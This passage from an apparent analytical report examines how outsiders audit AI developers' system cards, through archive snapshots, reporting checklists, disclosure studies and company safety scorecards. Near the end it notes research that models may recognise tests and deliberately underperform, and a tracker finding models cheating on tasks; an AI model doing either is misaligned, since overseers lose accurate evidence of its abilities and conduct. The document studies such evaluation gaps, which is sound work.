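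Even when a promise still holds, removing it from the hub without notice leaves readers with an incomplete list of the company's promises and no reason to look for the missing ones.

### Revisions that developers announce

Developers can avoid most of this suspicion by adding a dated note when they revise a page. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on April 23, 2026, and states on the card's web page that it updated the card the next day with more information about safeguards for outside developers' use of the model. Readers of the note therefore know that this information was not in the original card.

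OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, when only a small group of partners had access to the model, and said it would publish an updated version at general release. The final card, published on July 9, has a section headed "Change log". OpenAI also labels a later passage in that card, on an automated attacker called GPT-Red, "Added August 3, 2026".

Because both versions are public, a reader can compare them in a few minutes. The preview's introduction lists five important points, and the final card's lists six. The added point is that Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which may also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI removed a paragraph explaining that it had limited the preview at the US government's request. The scores for prompt injection and HealthBench are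 the same in both versions, as is the forecast of harassment violations. This comparison would have been impossible if OpenAI had replaced the preview at the same address without keeping a copy.

A declared revision still needs checking. The note on the GPT-5.5 page mentions an addition, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI also removed or altered anything that day without a copy from April 23. Omissions from revision notes are easy to overlook. For example, the change log of OpenAI's safety framework left out a weakened promise on fine-tuning.

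In its post for Astra, OpenAI discloses only some of its revisions. The footnote about Sol's ExploitBench score is an open correction, and better than most corrections. But OpenAI does not mention there that the hallucination rate or the FrontierMath scores had changed.

### What a monitoring service records

Some services automatically save web pages every day. ConductAtlas monitors documents published by technology companies, including system cards. For each change, it logs the times of the old and new copies, a 64-character hash of each version, the number of sentences added, removed or modified, and the text before and after. It also writes a short summary of the change and rates its severity.

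Most of what it catches is trivial. Three of its log entries from summer 2026 concern an OpenAI card page for GPT-5, another for GPT-5.5 and a Google model card for Gemini. In all three, the differences come from links to other pages or similar web-page furniture:

- For GPT-5, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded two modified sentences out of 14. The "Keep reading" list at the bottom of the page had gained a link about Astra and lost one about data retention.
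- For GPT-5.5, the page went from ten sentences to nine. The same list had changed, along with the page title.
- For Gemini, ConductAtlas found one modified sentence out of 70, in a list of Google's latest model cards.

A hash can't distinguish a new link from a new score, because either one changes it completely. The share of the text that changed can also be misleading. In the GPT-5.5 entry, three of ten sentences differed, but none of them was about safety testing.

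The automatic summaries can also mislead readers. In its summary of the GPT-5.5 change, ConductAtlas wrote that OpenAI had removed a link to its account of the Hugging Face incident, and described a shift away from "specific prior security incidents". The link had only moved down the list, and it still appears in the new text printed below the summary. A critic who repeated the summary would have wrongly accused OpenAI of hiding the incident. ConductAtlas did rate the change as low severity.

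A more serious weakness of the same entry is that the page ConductAtlas compared for GPT-5.5 is a short introduction with a link to the full card, as is the one for GPT-5. If OpenAI had changed a biology score in the full card, these logs would not have shown it. The monitored Gemini page is more useful because it includes Google's conclusions about its thresholds.

A monitor would produce fewer false alarms if it ignored menus and link lists and compared the evaluation tables cell by cell. It would also need to follow the links to the full documents. A person would still have to read the changes, because a program can't reliably distinguish a corrected typo from an attempt to hide a poor score.

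### The chance of catching a short-lived version

Some versions stay online for only an hour or two, and a monitor can easily miss them. Suppose a version is live for d hours and a service copies the page every T hours. If d is at least T, the service will copy the version at least once. If d is less than T, the probability of catching it is d/T, because the wait between the version's appearance and the next copy is equally likely to be any length from zero to T hours, and the service catches the version only if that wait is shorter than d.

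The snapshots show that Astra's first set of figures was live from at least 2:23 to 3:11 pm, or 48 minutes. A service that copied the page once a day would have had about a 3% chance of catching it (48 of 1,440 minutes). If the figures were live for the longest possible period, from 2 pm to 5:20 pm, the chance rises to about 14%. A daily monitor would therefore probably have missed the version that made Forlini's article possible. To have a 90% chance of catching a version that is live for 48 minutes, a service would have to copy the page about every 53 minutes.

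Monitoring services copy pages on a schedule, which can produce a record more misleading than one that misses a change entirely. ConductAtlas made its September copies of the two OpenAI pages a few minutes after midnight UTC, shortly after 8 pm Eastern. If a service had copied the Astra post at that time each day, its first copy would probably have shown the 2% hallucination rate and its second the restored 4.2%. A reader of that log would conclude that OpenAI had first published 2% and then raised it, because the log would not show that 4.2% was the original figure.

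The Internet Archive does not copy pages at regular intervals. It took five snapshots of the Astra post in 48 minutes and then none for more than two hours. If copies arrive at random moments with an average gap of T hours, the chance of catching a version that stays up for d hours is 1 − e^(−d/T), so even a version that lasts as long as the average gap would be missed about 37% of the time. Any figures that OpenAI posted at 3:20 pm and replaced at 5 pm would be missing from the archive.

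Given these numbers, a simple schedule for monitoring system cards would be to copy the page every few minutes on launch day, when figures are most likely to change, and once a day after that. Readers who can't keep this schedule can save the page and the PDF as soon as a model comes out.

### Files that nobody copied and changes that nobody explained

An archive contains only what its crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) reached or what someone asked it to save. A launch post attracts many visitors, but a PDF several clicks away may have no snapshot from its first week. Comparing the text of two snapshots also can't detect a new value in a chart published as an image.

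Website owners can also block crawlers. According to The Next Web, 241 news sites in nine countries block at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers, largely because publishers fear that AI companies use archived articles as training data. In late 2025, The New York Times introduced what Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called a "hard block". Blocks by news publishers affect this research because outsiders rely on news reports for what AI companies told journalists. Publishers also revise their pages, as Fortune did with its headline about GPT-5.3-Codex. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the Archive is often "the only source for seeing those changes".

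An AI developer could block the same crawlers from its system cards. Outsiders would then lose the most trusted source of dated copies and have to rely on PDFs and hashes they had saved themselves. The block would not prove that the company had anything to hide, since it might share the newspapers' worries about copying.

Even a complete archive doesn't show why a page was changed. Snapshots of the Astra post show that a rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and Forlini later found it back at 4.2%. The copies would look the same whether someone had fixed an error, chosen a better run or pasted the wrong column. The archive also doesn't show why OpenAI withdrew the post, and OpenAI gave Fortune three different answers to that question.

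## Checking reports against reporting checklists

Readers can check a report against a list of what a sound account of a test should contain, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the score that human experts get. This helps when there is no earlier report to compare with, or when the developer made no promise about a test, as is true of many tests. Researchers write the list first, with a rule for when each item counts as present, and then go through the report one test at a time. Ideally, two people do this separately and compare their results.

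Critics write these checklists, so a developer that leaves out an item has not broken a commitment. Organisations that rate whole companies use similar lists, but the studies below score documents.

### Three biology reports and the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's scores, the comparison scores and the conclusions. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and numbers of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a program does.

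Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three 2025 reports: OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's card for Claude 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report of June 27, which came ten weeks after the six-page card that critics had complained about. All three predate STREAM, so no developer could have followed it.

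For most tests, two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down why. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. For lack of time, only one analyst did the first pass on the Gemini report. The team scored question-and-answer benchmarks and left out adversarial testing and trials with human participants.

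No report came close to a full score. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The gaps differed by developer. Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any report, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met, eight of them fully.

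None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None contained a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

Two of the gaps changed how the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its performance was worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test.

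OpenAI's o3 card had a similar problem. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, but the test's makers later recommended asking for all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI switched to the harder format in the GPT-5 card before Reed and colleagues published their paper, so the paper didn't prompt the change.

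Developers have reasons for some of these omissions. For example, a sample question could help an attacker or leak into training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI once did, and having an independent party vouch for the elicitation details a company withholds. STREAM gives credit for withheld details if an outsider attests to them.

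### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM covers the test itself, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances around it, such as who the testers were, what access they had and who paid them. It scores 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers, from October 2023 to February 2025, on nine components. Each component gets 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account.

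The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what was being evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and paid. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and only three on integrity, and none earned full marks on either.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards contain, including excerpts from outside testers' reports. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake the excerpts for the testers' full findings.

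Scores varied as much within a company as between companies. Of two Google documents dated December 2024, the Gemma 2 card scored 0.56 and the Gemini 1.5 paper scored 1.44, the highest in the survey. One document is therefore a poor guide to a company's habits. The survey also measured only what the reports described, so a developer that wrote that nobody had reviewed its tests, and justified this, would have earned full marks for review.

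### Tests before and after safeguards

A single score for a dangerous ability can mislead readers who don't know whether the model's safeguards were on. Tests without safeguards estimate what a thief or a successful attacker could get from the model, and tests with them show whether the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) that developers should publish both. Their survey for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, covered seven systems, and only OpenAI's o1 had both kinds of result.

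| System | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with few details |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | One sentence, version unclear | One sentence, version unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Card not yet published | Card not yet published |

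Meta wrote one sentence, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers couldn't tell how often the low-refusal version still declined to answer. Each refusal could have lowered the score.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why both results matter. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that the knowledge scores did not show.

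### How much of the biology evidence came from quizzes

Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the same generation of reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They calculated the share of each developer's biology evidence that came from closed-ended questions, mostly multiple-choice, that a program can grade. In June 2025 the share was about 40% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind.

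The percentages come from small counts of four in ten, two in four and four in five. They also depend on what counts as one evaluation. Ho and Berg treated the four LAB-Bench tests in Anthropic's card as one. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to seven in 13, or 54%, and make Anthropic look more dependent on quizzes than OpenAI.

Anyone can compare quiz scores across models and companies, and a low score is reassuring. A high score is ambiguous, because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is very different from carrying it out, and models were already close to the maximum score on most public biology quizzes. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the evidence could not rule out the danger.

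The remaining tests were often described in too little detail to interpret. For example, Anthropic ran a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and set the threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. The card did not give the range of possible scores. This item would still have counted as present on a checklist that required only a stated threshold.

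### What later cards have changed

Developers have since filled some of these gaps. Ho and Berg complained that OpenAI gave no risk thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI's later cards include them for several biology tests, which comes close to what STREAM asks for. The GPT-5.3-Codex card also reports refusal rates, which were missing from Anthropic's "low-refusal" results.

Elicitation has improved too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card with describing how Anthropic varied the model's computation in cyber and biology tests, including results over five attempts. According to the institute, outside testers had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters turned off. That is a step towards testing without safeguards, although it doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. Meta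 had summed up Llama 3.1 in a sentence, but its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a table of chemical and biological tests and warns that they did not cover every relevant ability.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian institute Simula, compared the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about training data contaminated with test material, though it still judged Anthropic more forthcoming on contamination than OpenAI or Google. It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer customers.

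Comparisons of disclosure over time can mislead if they cover only model cards. *ES-Trace* (2026) applied one checklist to 28 pairs of releases from the same model families, first to the cards alone and then to the cards plus the documents they cite. The balance of improvements and regressions could change once the coders read the cited documents. The study covers the ethical sourcing of coding models, not safety testing, but the result applies to both. Anyone who scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on its April card and ignored the June report would make the same mistake.

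### Checking results by the thousand

People can code three reports by hand but not thousands, so *Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 reporting proposal, includes a program that collects published results and checks which fields are filled in. According to the paper's abstract, the collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). Many of the results come from leaderboards and testing software, so the findings describe public reporting in general more than system cards.

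The team grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. Temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%. In 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

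Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of model and benchmark pairings had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Such differences could reveal a mismatch in checkpoint or settings that no single document would show. The threshold does not account for chance variation between runs, so some of the 94 may be noise.

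The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation on the project's list, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This is the most quotable figure but also the weakest, because the team had automatically generated description cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and those cards supply many of the fields. Much of the shortfall probably comes from documentation that the program hadn't collected, rather than documentation that nobody had published. A temperature printed in a PDF that the program never read would also count as missing.

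Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) made a separate proposal with nearly the same name, *EvalCards*. They wrote short summaries by hand for three popular models and had trouble finding consistent details even for those.

### How far coders agree

Reed and colleagues published no agreement rate, and they wrote that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) measured agreement between two coders from outside the team, who applied an eight-item checklist to system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. The items included whether a document described the elicitation and whether the model could have seen the answers.

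The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of codes on which the two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Angulo and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses. Across 29 documents, kappa for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder recoded some of the documents, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.84, so carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement.

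Kappa can exaggerate disagreement between coders when almost every answer is "absent". For one item, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents but had a kappa of 0.00. That would happen if one coder marked all 29 documents "absent" and the other marked 23 of them "absent". The agreement expected by chance would then also be 23 in 29, or 79%, so kappa would be zero.

Other disagreements were real. The coders were supposed to score the first capability result in each document, but they named the same benchmark in only 25 of 35. A third person settled 98 (35%) of the 280 codes that both assigned. Zhu, who coded commitments in safety frameworks with Claude models as extra coders, had a similar share of disputed rows (249 of 710).

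The threshold for counting an item as reported can affect the results more than who does the coding. Angulo and colleagues found that 13% of documents fully described the elicitation, while 92% described at least some of it, so a critic could truthfully report either figure. Studies that publish their coding rule and the reason for each code are therefore far more useful than those that publish only totals.

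The developers can also catch errors. Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary of its scores with the reasons for them, and considered the objections before finalising the scores. That round of correction makes the published scores the best-tested of the hand-coded results here.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of its survey, is dated July 17 but describes the system card for o3, the model behind Deep Research, as a future release that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had published that card in April, so the criticism was already wrong when the summary appeared.

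### Missing description and hidden results

A high checklist score means that the developer described its published tests well. Reed and colleagues scored only the benchmarks that appeared in a report, so a test that the developer left out did not lower the score. Omitting a test can even raise the average. Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer, reports three biology tests that meet 15, 14 and 6 of 20 criteria, for an average of 11.7. If it omits the third test, the average rises to 14.5, although readers now know less about the model.

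Checklists that ask for a whole category of evidence are better at revealing omissions, because readers can see when a category is empty. Bowen and colleagues could show that Google published no results for Gemini 1.5 without safeguards, but not whether Google had any.

A developer can also fill in a checklist item with vague text. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched model cards for safety terms and found that their frequency depended mostly on which company wrote the card. Many safety sections gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. Dhar and colleagues use the term "compliance washing" for the wider risk that developers will meet a rule with incomplete or selectively positive disclosures.

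Angulo and colleagues accept the same limit for their own disclosure form, which "makes an absent claim conspicuous, not a false one impossible". They found that system cards were the easiest documents to code but disclosed the least, which they attribute to a page budget shared among dozens of tests. That is a fair explanation for a short card but less convincing for one of more than 200 pages, and most of the missing items would take only a line each.

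Checklists are most useful for catching evaluations run on a different checkpoint or under different settings from the product on sale. Under STREAM, developers should report the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. Outsiders can compare these details with the product, or ask the developer for them if the report omits them.

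## Scorecards and trackers that rate companies

Scorecards grade AI companies on a common list of practices, and trackers record what each company has published. Both let readers compare companies and spot gaps, such as missing cybersecurity tests from a developer whose rivals report them. They seldom uncover a particular missing result, because the people who compile them mostly read the same public documents as everyone else.

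### Which companies have a safety framework

The simplest tracker, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives no grades. It lists published safety frameworks, along with companies that promised one at the Seoul summit and have not published it. The promised frameworks were due at the February 2025 summit in France. A month later the list had eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and by December it had only twelve.

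Days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) reported on the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. It also noted strengths, for example that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deceptive behaviour.

METR listed both Meta and xAI as having a framework. This is compatible with the Midas Project's assessment because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project judged whether it contained everything the company had promised. To find out whether a company kept its word, a reader needs the Midas Project's assessment, which depends much more on the grader's opinion. The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously.

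SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates how well each company's framework identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. In a 2025 study, it scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score means that the framework is vague or incomplete, not that the company skipped a test.

A company without a framework is harder to accuse of an omission. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework in July 2026, so critics can't point to a test it promised to run and then left out.

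### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks, with 37 indicators in six domains that include risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute has published four editions, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

For the latest edition, the institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies until June 3 and sent each a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It publishes the evidence but keeps the individual grades confidential.

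The table combines the July 2026 results with those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the December grades. The last column lists the areas of dangerous-capability and behaviour testing in which the institute found no risk test on the company's flagship model. The five possible areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research and development (whether a model can speed up AI research), scheming, and manipulation.

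| Company | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Areas with no reported risk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | Manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | C+ | None |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Manipulation |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | F | All five |
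| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) | F | All five |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | D- | AI research and development |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | F | All five |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F | All five |

Letter grades can mislead. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December and July, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. The institute even calls that score a C+ in one passage of the same report. Over the whole year, OpenAI's score went up.

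The overall rank is also a poor guide to missing evaluations. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, partly because it failed the domain on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. The institute had just added an indicator for such incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI overall, although neither reported a risk test in any of the five areas. Each got an F for risk assessment and a D- for its safety framework, while xAI got a D- and a D. If the institute had graded only those two domains, xAI would have come fifth.

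DeepSeek's grades suggest that some grade changes have little to do with what companies report about testing. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's flagship model in December or July, yet the company's overall grade fell from a D to an F. Evidence from other domains may explain part of the drop. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and readers can't tell how much that mattered without the individual grades.

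### What the index found about missing tests

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found substantive testing for large-scale dangers at only three of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A year later, Meta and xAI also reported tests in biology and cybersecurity. Meta's reporting changed the most. In December 2025 the institute had noted that Meta mentioned biological and chemical tests of Llama 4 without describing any method, and it had found nothing on AI research or scheming. Meta's report on its next flagship, Muse Spark, covers all of these.

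An entry of "Not Mentioned" in the institute's evidence means only that its staff found no mention. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company tests badly or discloses badly. Some of these entries have a known explanation. OpenAI has none of the manipulation tests the institute looked for, but it had announced in 2025 that persuasion was no longer a tracked category in its safety framework. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on a public test of finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of ability and drew no conclusion about risk.

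The index is most useful on human uplift trials. These are controlled experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and they come closer to measuring real danger than a quiz does. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models, although three of the companies had been involved in trials of earlier ones:

- Anthropic ran two trials on Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7 it relied on expert attackers and automated tests.
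- OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the GPT-5 card of August 2025.
- Google did not mention one in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outside laboratory had earlier run a trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of a developer reporting a kind of test for one model and not for the next. Anthropic disclosed the change, and it had already decided that Opus 4.7 needed strict safeguards against help with known biological weapons. A new trial on known weapons would probably not have changed those safeguards, but it could have shown whether the newer model helped people more than the older one did.

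The survey produced evidence that was not in the system cards. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A card that lists the outside testers and their results would not show this timing.

The institute also recorded whether each company had changed its model after the final safety tests, in which case the released checkpoint would differ from the tested one. These entries probably come from the survey, since only the five companies that answered it have an entry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the version they had tested. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests but described all the changes in its documentation.

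The institute can't check these answers and says it "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. For example, Z.ai's released model may well be the one it tested, but the company published no details of the tests, so readers have no result to compare with the model.

### Whether the tests support the companies' claims

A company can report every test it ran and still not show that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this argument about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He runs AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices, and its companion site AI Safety Claims, which examines the reasoning in their evaluation reports.

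When a company argues from test results that a model is not too dangerous, it needs to explain which results would have been dangerous and why. Stein-Perlman found that the three companies usually did not explain this, especially for biology and cybersecurity, where the models' results often looked strong. He also criticized the companies for not drawing out their models' full abilities, which made the scores too low, and for publishing too little for outsiders to estimate by how much.

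One of his examples was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which placed them just below its High threshold. It reported four biology tests. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 below the threshold or what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

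A company could answer with Ho and Berg's point that quiz scores are weak evidence of laboratory skill. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it also weakens the company's own case, because high scores then can't show that a model is safe. Stein-Perlman's criticism is that the companies haven't given adequate reasons for saying their models weren't dangerous, which could be true even if the models are safe.

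The companies have answered part of the criticism in their later cards. OpenAI has added thresholds for several biology tests, and because it now rates its leading models High in biology, it no longer has to argue that they fall short of that level. Anthropic explained why it thought Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the official responsible for its scaling policy judged that the model could not replace senior researchers. This is the kind of reasoning Stein-Perlman asked for, but outsiders cannot check the official's judgement.

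A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint in July 2025, writing that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". This is weaker confirmation than an independent review would be, because the institute credits Stein-Perlman's two sites as an inspiration for its index, and the reviewer may have known his analysis, published a month earlier.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has since argued that alignment assessments are also less reliable than system cards suggest. These assessments test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Models may recognise that they are being tested and deliberately perform badly, and developers may not draw out the models' full ability to act covertly. A card could then report every result accurately and still give readers too much confidence.

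### Whether the trackers agree

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores how much companies disclose about their main models. It covers 15 areas, including training data, access to the model and monitoring after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average in the first edition, in 2023, was 37.

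The averages before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers added indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. For example, if ten companies average 58 and three more join with 14 points each (xAI's score), the average drops to about 48 even though none of the original ten has disclosed less. The newcomers' actual effect was probably smaller, because xAI tied for the lowest score.

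The Stanford index and the AI Safety Index rank xAI differently. In the 2025 Stanford edition, xAI tied for last with the image company Midjourney. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, it came fourth of eight, ahead of Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Fortune (2025). Both indexes placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above xAI.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each index rewards. The Stanford index gives points for describing training data and computing power, while the safety panel gives credit for dangerous-capability tests and a safety framework. IBM scored highest on the Stanford index, with 95 points, but does not appear in the safety index, which concentrates on companies with the most capable models. A high transparency score is therefore weak evidence that a company has reported its dangerous-capability tests.

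Some critics object to the criteria. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, said that the approach penalised open-source work, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can build their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models. The objection is reasonable when Mistral is graded on safeguards that its customers control, but it doesn't justify publishing no dangerous-capability tests, because a company can't take back weights that other people have already downloaded. Companies that publish weights aren't necessarily open about other things either, as the Stanford researchers found when they gave low scores to DeepSeek and Meta.

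The startup Gray Swan runs its own tests instead of relying on company documents. In its Frontier Hazard Tracker, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. This ranking roughly matches the one in the AI Safety Index. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, so the ranking depends on which behaviour Gray Swan tests.

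### Shared evidence and old data

Trackers may agree without having confirmed each other's findings, because they use the same sources and sometimes each other's work. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks and received SaferAI's underlying evidence, although its own panel does the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and adds newer papers. If SaferAI missed a clause in a framework, the institute's panel could easily miss it too.

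| Tracker | Who decides | Main evidence | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents and a company survey | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Published frameworks | July 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Published frameworks | February 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Public information on safety practices | September 2025 |
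| AI Safety Claims | Zach Stein-Perlman | Evaluation reports | September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | Company disclosures | 2025 edition |
| METR's list of frameworks | No grades | Published frameworks | December 2025, in a companion report |

One-person projects go out of date quickly. By July 2026 neither of Stein-Perlman's sites had changed for about ten months, according to the Future of Life Institute, so neither covered GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

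Even a well-staffed index lags behind the companies' model releases. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published in July. In between, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, so the risk-assessment grades for both companies were based on older models.

The grades also depend on who gives them. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Another member, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, and her colleague there, Nathan Calvin, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. A strict panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. Readers who distrust the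 panel can still use the evidence sheets, which cite the system card pages they describe.

### Which omissions the trackers reported first

The Midas Project has the best record of finding omissions before anyone else reported them. Its Watchtower tracks changes to companies' policies, and the group found that Anthropic had removed commitments from its website. The group also made the first widely reported complaint under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex. It made these findings by reading individual documents closely, not through its grades.

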